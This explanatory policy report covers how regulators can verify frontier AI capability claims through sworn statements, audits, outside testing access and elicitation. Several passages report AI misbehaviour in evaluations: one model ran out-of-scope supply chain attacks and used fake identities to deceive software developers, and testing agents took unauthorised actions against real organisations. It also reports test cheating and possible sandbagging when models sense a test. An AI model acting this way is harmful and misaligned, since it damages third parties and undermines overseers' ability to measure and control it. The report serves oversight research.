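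If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This high standard should make employees more willing to speak. However, these protections cover only staff with the relevant safety duties. A salesperson who saw the results of a suppressed test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had no whistleblower rules, so employees there would also depend on general labour law.

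### Whether a government can compel the statement

A developer might argue that the US Constitution's free speech protections mean it cannot be forced to make statements. xAI, the developer of Grok, made this argument against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material.

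In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints long extracts from his order. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. Under the test he applied, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

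xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

The order is encouraging for regulators who want factual disclosures, but it doesn't settle whether they can demand sworn statements about dangerous capabilities. Judge Bernal relied on the information's value to customers, and a confidential report to officials wouldn't inform them. But courts may be more lenient about a confidential report because it is a smaller intrusion, since the company doesn't have to say anything in public.

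Statements of fact may also be easier to compel than predictions. In November 2026 the same appeals court ruled on two of California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the state may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but may not, for now, require them to report climate-related financial risk. The court also blocked the reporting of indirect emissions, so the difference between facts and forecasts does not fully explain the ruling. Even so, a requirement to disclose test results looks more likely to survive in court than a requirement to give an opinion about catastrophic risk.

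### When lying pays

A purely self-interested company would lie if the gain was larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the authorities both discover the lie and punish it, lying pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*.

In the Tarn example, whose figures are invented, the company must add safeguards if it reports the first run, in which Tarn-2 broke into 28% of the networks. The safeguards would cost $40 million in delays and lost sales. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as it is for one violation in California, lying is cheaper even if Tarn is certain to be caught. Prosecutors might count several false documents as several violations, but lying would cost more than reporting only if they counted more than 40.

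With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable. Whistleblowers can reduce this figure a lot. Suppose 20 employees know about the first run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so a penalty of about $120 million would be enough. If the authorities could prove the necessary knowledge in only half the cases that came to light, the figure would rise to about $240 million.

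Federal criminal law partly solves the problem of small fixed fines by letting courts impose a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. When *F* equals 2*G*, lying is profitable whenever the chance of punishment is below 50%, however large the gain. A 50% chance of punishment is still hard to achieve for a lie about an internal test.

The calculation is different for the person who signs. Suppose the chief executive would get a $1 million bonus if Tarn-2 launched on time, and would consider a criminal conviction as bad as losing $30 million. Lying would be worthwhile for her only if the chance of conviction was below about 3%. Personal liability can therefore deter a lie even when the company would treat the penalty as a business expense. This is the best argument for requiring a named signatory, which California's law doesn't do.

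Real executives don't follow the formula exactly. Many won't lie whatever the odds of getting caught, and others may badly underestimate those odds. Losing customers' trust may also hurt a company far more than any fine would.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is the best-known recent case of a manufacturer defeating a certification system. To sell a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the carmaker supplies much of the test evidence. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the standard laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the controls worked less well, and the agency found that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

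The laboratory figures were real measurements, but Volkswagen concealed the software that made them worthless as a guide to ordinary driving. Although the agency tested some cars itself, laboratory tests that followed the standard procedure produced the same reassuring results.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned the tests and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

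In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. A US court sentenced one manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison. The threat of punishment had not prevented about six years of deception, probably because the people involved thought detection was unlikely, and even a penalty of billions of dollars deters very little if *p* is close to zero.

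This is only one case, and nobody hears about the frauds that certification prevented. But the case is good evidence that certificates need a tester who is independent of the manufacturer and can choose conditions the manufacturer doesn't expect. A regulator that only re-ran Tarn's published test in Tarn's set-up could repeat the agency's mistake.

### Honest signatories who are wrong

Penalties for lying don't prevent sincere mistakes. Tarn's chief executive could report every run truthfully and still be wrong about what Tarn-2 can do, because her staff allowed only one attempt per network or didn't know which tools would help. This is the main limit of a sworn statement, and it affects elicitation most, because a developer can't report an ability it hasn't found.

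A possible reply is that liability makes companies check more carefully. A chief executive who risks prison will want evidence before she signs, and her managers will want it from their staff. Requirements like those in Sarbanes-Oxley and the final version of SB 1047 encourage this by making officers evaluate the company's controls or explain how they checked.

The reply is much stronger under some legal standards than others. If the law punishes only statements the signatory knows are false, ignorance is a defence, and a company may prefer not to run a test that could produce an awkward result. The rule about deliberate avoidance helps only in clear cases. California's standard gives companies a better incentive to test, since a company that had barely tested its model would struggle to show that its reassuring statement was reasonable. A regulator could strengthen that incentive by specifying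 a minimum amount of testing, as the EU's Code of Practice does to some extent.

A company can test its model only with the methods it has, however much it fears a penalty. If nobody yet knows how to elicit a particular capability, a harsher penalty will lead the company to produce more paperwork or refuse to sign, but it won't improve the measurement.

### What an auditor adds

An auditor can check what happened instead of relying on the signatory's word. How much auditors check varies a great deal, so other professions distinguish between levels of assurance. For *limited assurance*, an accountant makes enquiries and does some analysis, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the claims are materially wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the claims are right in all material respects. This gives a high level of confidence but not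 a guarantee.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers, based on how much access and time the auditor has. An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor inspect or alter the model's inner workings.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
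|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Intentional concealment; abilities that need sophisticated elicitation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the internals; records, logs and staff interviews | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
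| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs; short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The first level is weaker than the word "audit" may suggest. The auditor runs private tests and reads documents, but relies heavily on what Brundage and colleagues call representations, which are formal assertions of fact by company staff. A regulator that receives both a sworn statement from Tarn and an AAL-1 opinion on Tarn may therefore have only one source of evidence. The example conclusion for this level is cautious, stating that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence" that the system can reliably help with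 novel cyberattacks.

At the second level, the auditor would have a good chance of exposing Tarn's suppressed run. The auditor would see samples of the testing logs, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-2 audit can detect "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results". The auditor would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models to check whether they are the same model. But the auditor would assume that the sampled areas were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving them. If Tarn had run the first test on a separate set of machines and kept the logs out of the sample, the auditor could easily miss it.

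Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of them have a conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain business from mandatory audits. But the group is open about what the cheaper levels can't detect.

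Any opinion also goes out of date, because a developer may change a filter, add a tool or update the model a week after the auditor signs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each opinion to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reaches harsh conclusions may lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied the effect of this arrangement on factory pollution audits in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings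 checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The result is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty, although measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging an AI model. There are also far fewer competent AI auditors than pollution auditors, so random assignment might give a difficult job to someone who couldn't do it.

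Brundage and colleagues suggest protections including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. At AAL-3 and above, funding would have to come from someone other than the company under audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants. They think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

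Illinois has adopted a few of these ideas. On 6 July 2026 it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The lead auditor must sign the report. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

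The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. The Act has no waiting period for staff who move between the two. Its penalties apply to developers, not auditors, so an auditor who signed a careless report would worry mainly about contracts, reputation and other laws. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to identify, but wouldn't change who pays them.

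Illinois auditors will have access to unredacted versions of developers' published documents and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it and send it to the state, but can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from both copies. State officials may therefore have to rely on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

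The auditor also has a fairly narrow task under the Act, which is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer writes the framework and chooses its own capability thresholds. An auditor could correctly certify that Tarn had followed its framework exactly, even if the framework called for 40 of the 50 test networks to run obsolete industrial software.

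## Outside testing through a controlled connection

An Illinois auditor will judge whether a developer followed its own rules, and could do so without running the model. Government institutes and private evaluators do run the model. They connect to the developer's servers, give the model tasks and record what it does, while the weights stay where they are. This gives the regulator a measurement that the developer didn't make, although the developer still supplies the model, the connection and much of the background information.

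### From agreement to report

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models, often before their release. To test Tarn-2, it would need Tarn's agreement, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The agreement would need to cover what the testers may do, how they must protect what they learn, and who may publish the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement among the legal safeguards.

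Tarn would then choose which version to supply. A model keeps changing until its training ends, so people who test it before release may get a *checkpoint*, the state of the model at one moment in training.

Tarn would also have to decide which safeguards to remove. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a "helpful-only" version hasn't had that training. Many developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything dangerous. They can switch these off for a particular tester. If either safeguard remains, the score partly measures the safeguards, as Tarn's own score may have done.

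Testers therefore deliberately work with a version of the model that customers can't buy. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that weren't commercially available, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The results describe the underlying models but don't show how hard it is to get past the safeguards. To measure that, testers need a second round with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their classifiers for this purpose, along with details of known weaknesses.

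Testers also need to know which tools the product will have, or they may test the model with too few. They need the developer's own test results too, so that they can look into any disagreement. OpenAI once told METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was useful to know, but METR could not check it.

The developer usually learns the results, partly so that it can fix problems before release. How much the public learns varies. AISI publishes many of its findings on its own website, as does Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber abilities. If only the developer may publish, it can choose which findings to mention in its system card. A regulator that relies on outside tests should therefore insist that testers send it their full results directly, even if some details are too dangerous to publish.

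### Three aspects of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of outside testers' access, rather than using the common single scale from black-box to white-box. The aspects are what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

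| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box.* Send inputs and see outputs; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read the model's written reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | *Minimal.* Topics included in and excluded from the training data; intended behaviour; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training; system prompt, tools and permissions; assertions about internal tests; the safeguards, their design and their performance | At least 20 business days |
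| AL2 | *Grey-box.* Fine-tune the model on any data; change how it selects its words; see the probabilities of output tokens; see the classifiers' responses | *Substantial.* How the product connects to tools and data; the settings it runs with; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | *White-box.* See and change the model's internal calculations; fine-tune it towards a goal the testers define; inspect the classifiers directly | *Comprehensive.* Detailed contents of the training data; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds and safety datasets; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

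The table shows that black-box testing can be done with safeguards off. A tester at AL1 can use a helpful-only model with every classifier disabled, but can't retrain the model or look inside it, so the result depends heavily on how good the tester's prompts and tools are.

At AL2, testers can also train the model further. Access to token probabilities can save them many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. Testers who could only sample its answers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With token probabilities, they can feed in the answer and calculate its chance in one pass, though this works only for answers they can write down in advance.

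Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

The paper matches the three levels to standards in the EU's Code of Practice. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", which it describes as the minimum for a frontier model. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", which it describes as "clearly within reach" for developers now. AL3 is "more innovative", and nobody has tried it yet. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. On that reasoning, a regulator deciding whether to approve a much more capable model should ask for AL3.

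The paper describes testers at AL1 as having too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but its table gives them the same 20 business days as testers at AL2. The Code is open to interpretation, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could dispute which level the Code requires.

More of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. Token probabilities help testers who are short of time, because testers who have them need fewer samples. But testers with only three days can make little use of long internal reports, and even complete information about a model may not reveal a hidden flaw that shows up only in its internal calculations.

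### What the tests have found about hacking

AISI's best-known tests use *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

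Three successes in 10 runs give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the model's success rate. If the regulator's threshold were 20%, as in the Tarn example, this result would not show whether the model was above or below it. But it does prove that the model can carry out a long attack without human help, which no model had previously done on this test range.

The range was easier to attack than a well-run company network because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. On the other hand, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could defeat good defences.

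AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time by chance. However, the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The improvement was probably real, and a regulator that had relied on the first test would have underestimated a model with the same name. Testers using a remote connection can't easily tell for themselves whether the version they are testing is the one customers will get.

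AISI spent five months building a harder range called "Zero Energy" and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range had security tools and no planted route for an attacker. In results AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault didn't interrupt (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

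Perfect scores remove most of the doubt about sampling error, but they don't show how well the test matches real conditions. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' safeguards were off too, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. The test shows what these models could do inside a fairly well-protected network if nobody responded. AISI believes their true abilities probably go further.

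The "FrontierCyber" tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of an invented company. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When two outside testers using different methods find a large increase in capability, and the developer's own Critical rating is consistent with their results, a regulator can be fairly confident that the increase is real, even if each test has serious flaws.

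### What the tests have found about behaviour

Testers also look at what a model does without being told to. In September, AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI gave the model a security task inside a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of that task. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people would use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. In some attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

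AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. This could have raised the rate if the model attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, or lowered it if the model held back because it suspected a safety test. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would attack in ordinary use, but it is good evidence that the model was able to attack.

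A real incident in late July had already made the result harder to dismiss. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI noted in its own account that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

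AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This is much safer but less realistic, because a real attacker could download tools and look things up. The incident also gives developers a reasonable argument for being cautious about supplying versions with the safeguards off. An evaluator that wants one should have to show that it can contain the model.

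### Testing whether the model helps people

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone. For biological weapons, regulators may worry more about how much a model helps a person, since somebody has to do the laboratory work. An *uplift trial* measures this by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving only one group the model, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type that researchers commonly employ to carry genes into cells. All participants had the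 internet, and 77 of them also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had no AI models.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. People with the models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

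So few people in either group succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

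In other respects the trial was unusually careful. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so selective reporting is less of a concern than in most capability reports. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Hong and colleagues say it had no authority over the design.

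Elicitation is a bigger problem. The participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the model spot a problem. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. These are useful facts about novices in 2025, but a small group that had practised for months might get much more out of the models.

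The trial also used old models. It began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only towards the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and the results are very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The results are better evidence that high scores on biology questions may not translate into success in a laboratory.

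### Short deadlines

An uplift trial like this one takes about eight weeks, not counting analysis of the results. That is twice the EU Code's usual minimum of 20 business days, and developers have often allowed much less. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only one week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A week is short even for a test that runs automatically. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs of that length, one after another, would take about three weeks. Testers can run several attempts at once if the developer's servers allow it, so a limit on usage matters as much as the number of days. They also need time to search the records of each run for the kind of cheating METR found. A July 2026 post by AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

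The obvious remedy is a legal minimum testing period. But if Tarn keeps training the model during a longer test, the version tested may be well behind the one it releases. A regulator could require Tarn either to stop changing the model during testing or to allow a shorter second test of the final version. Testers can also prepare more before the testing period begins. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a named contact at the company to solve problems quickly.

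### Keeping the questions secret

Every question that testers send reaches the developer's servers, so the developer could train on it. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer could train its next model to fail or refuse those particular questions, which would lower the model's score and make it appear safer than it is.

Some governments are building private tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that models have never seen. Scale has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point is sound. Keeping the questions new is hard, however, because they stop being new once someone sends them to a developer's servers. Scale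 had already run about 30 models on its set.

A contract can forbid the developer from storing or training on the questions, though testers would struggle to detect a breach. To help detect one, they could keep part of the set in reserve. If a later model did much better or worse on the questions earlier models had seen than on equally difficult new ones, the developer would need to explain the gap. Secure hardware may eventually let testers use a model without its owner seeing their questions, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient first.

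The test environment can also reveal information to the model. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed environment identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that can do this may be able to work out that a government is testing it, even if the developer never looks at the questions.

### When the developer refuses

In September 2026, there were reports that AISI would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it would have been the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The December results show that OpenAI was still cooperating, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, but AISI could not have forced the company to provide that version.

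This dependence could also affect what testers publish, because an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. AISI has published some very unflattering results about OpenAI's models and continued to test them, which is mildly reassuring, though outsiders can't know what it may have decided not to publish.

One remedy is to make access compulsory. The EU has moved in this direction with its Code of Practice and the Commission's power to evaluate models, but Britain has not. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements and would work with developers on shared practices, which might later inform formal standards.

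A regulator that can block a release needs less additional power than AISI would. It can decline to approve Tarn-2 until an independent evaluator has tested a version with the safeguards off. If the developer refuses the test, the regulator can assume the model has dangerous capabilities. This works best for a government whose market the developer needs. The developer might choose not to sell in a smaller country that required this.

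If testers can't get any other access, they can open an ordinary account after the release. They would face the product's refusals, classifiers and usage limits, and the public would already have access to the model.

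## Why tests can understate what a model can do

If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it can, but a failure is inconclusive because they may have given it the wrong tools or stopped it too early. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability testers have drawn out of a model and what better methods would draw out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability applies only to the configuration tested unless it explains how testers elicited that capability.

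Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The available test detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 2% of those that don't. If the model succeeds at the test, the chance that it has the ability rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%. With better elicitation that raised the detection rate to 95%, a failure would lower the chance to about 5%. These figures are invented. Testers rarely know their detection rate, so they usually can't say how reassuring a failure is.

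A good score can also mislead, because the model's training data may have resembled the test questions, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. One reason is that these evaluations generally test one AI system at a time, while a real project might use several.

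A capable model can fail a test because testers gave it poor prompts or tools, because they allowed too few attempts or too little computing power, or because the ability would appear only after further training. It may also behave differently, and even underperform, when it notices signs of a test, so a low score may not reflect what it can do in real use.

### Tools and information

Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has observed that models which fail with a plain question and no tools often succeed when testers give them better support, according to *Frontier Lag*. For example, a model that has to write an attack without running any code can't find and fix its mistakes.

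A model's access to documents can matter as much as its access to software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when it had a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A test of what the model remembers would therefore underestimate how much it could help someone who had the right documents. Finding those documents is a separate skill, and a model with expert knowledge may well be better at it, though according to the paper there was no known direct test of this in large models.

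### Attempts and computing

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, and a low limit can understate what the model can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, the limit AISI had used in earlier estimates, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

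Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones", its 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A regulator that set the limit at 10 million would have seen every model fail to finish it.

A larger budget doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, they separately measured the gains from raising the usual budget and from letting the model submit more than one answer.

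| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
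| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These are averages, and the gains from a larger budget on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, which helps explain the small gains there. But HealthBench scores barely rose even though the usual budget was tiny, so a regulator can't assume that a larger budget would always raise a low score.

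Regulators can check whether a model's score is still rising when the test ends. On AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets. A token limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate a newer model's ability by much more.

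How much a model gains from repeated answers depends partly on whether it learns which ones are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. The scoring also counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, which overstates how useful the model is to someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone following laboratory advice may not find out for days. Testers should give the model about as much feedback as someone misusing it would have.

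Large token budgets are expensive, so testers need to decide when to stop. In work with Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success on hard challenges fell and then rose as the budget grew, because the extra tokens went increasingly to attempts that had already gone wrong. Stopping near the lowest cost per success uses a testing budget efficiently. But an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend well beyond that point, so a regulator should test some of the most worrying tasks with a much larger budget.

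### Whether black-box audits are enough

Testers can give a model better tools and larger budgets through an ordinary connection to the developer's servers, but they need more access to train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to let auditors do more than send inputs and read outputs.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but they can't run enough tests to prove that no such input exists.

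Access to the internals gives auditors other ways to search for harmful abilities. They can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can look for signs that the model has learned a particular concept, although Casper and colleagues accept that methods for this are imperfect. They can also fine-tune the model. Developers often train models to suppress harmful abilities, but other researchers have shown that further training on a few new examples can bring these abilities back.

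Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. When she audits a system, she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people, so she doesn't need to invent inputs. In her view, if a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor's job is to establish that it does, and the engineers can work out why. She thinks explanations of how an algorithm "thinks" are almost always nonsense. She also sees a conflict of interest in paying the same person to find problems and fix them.

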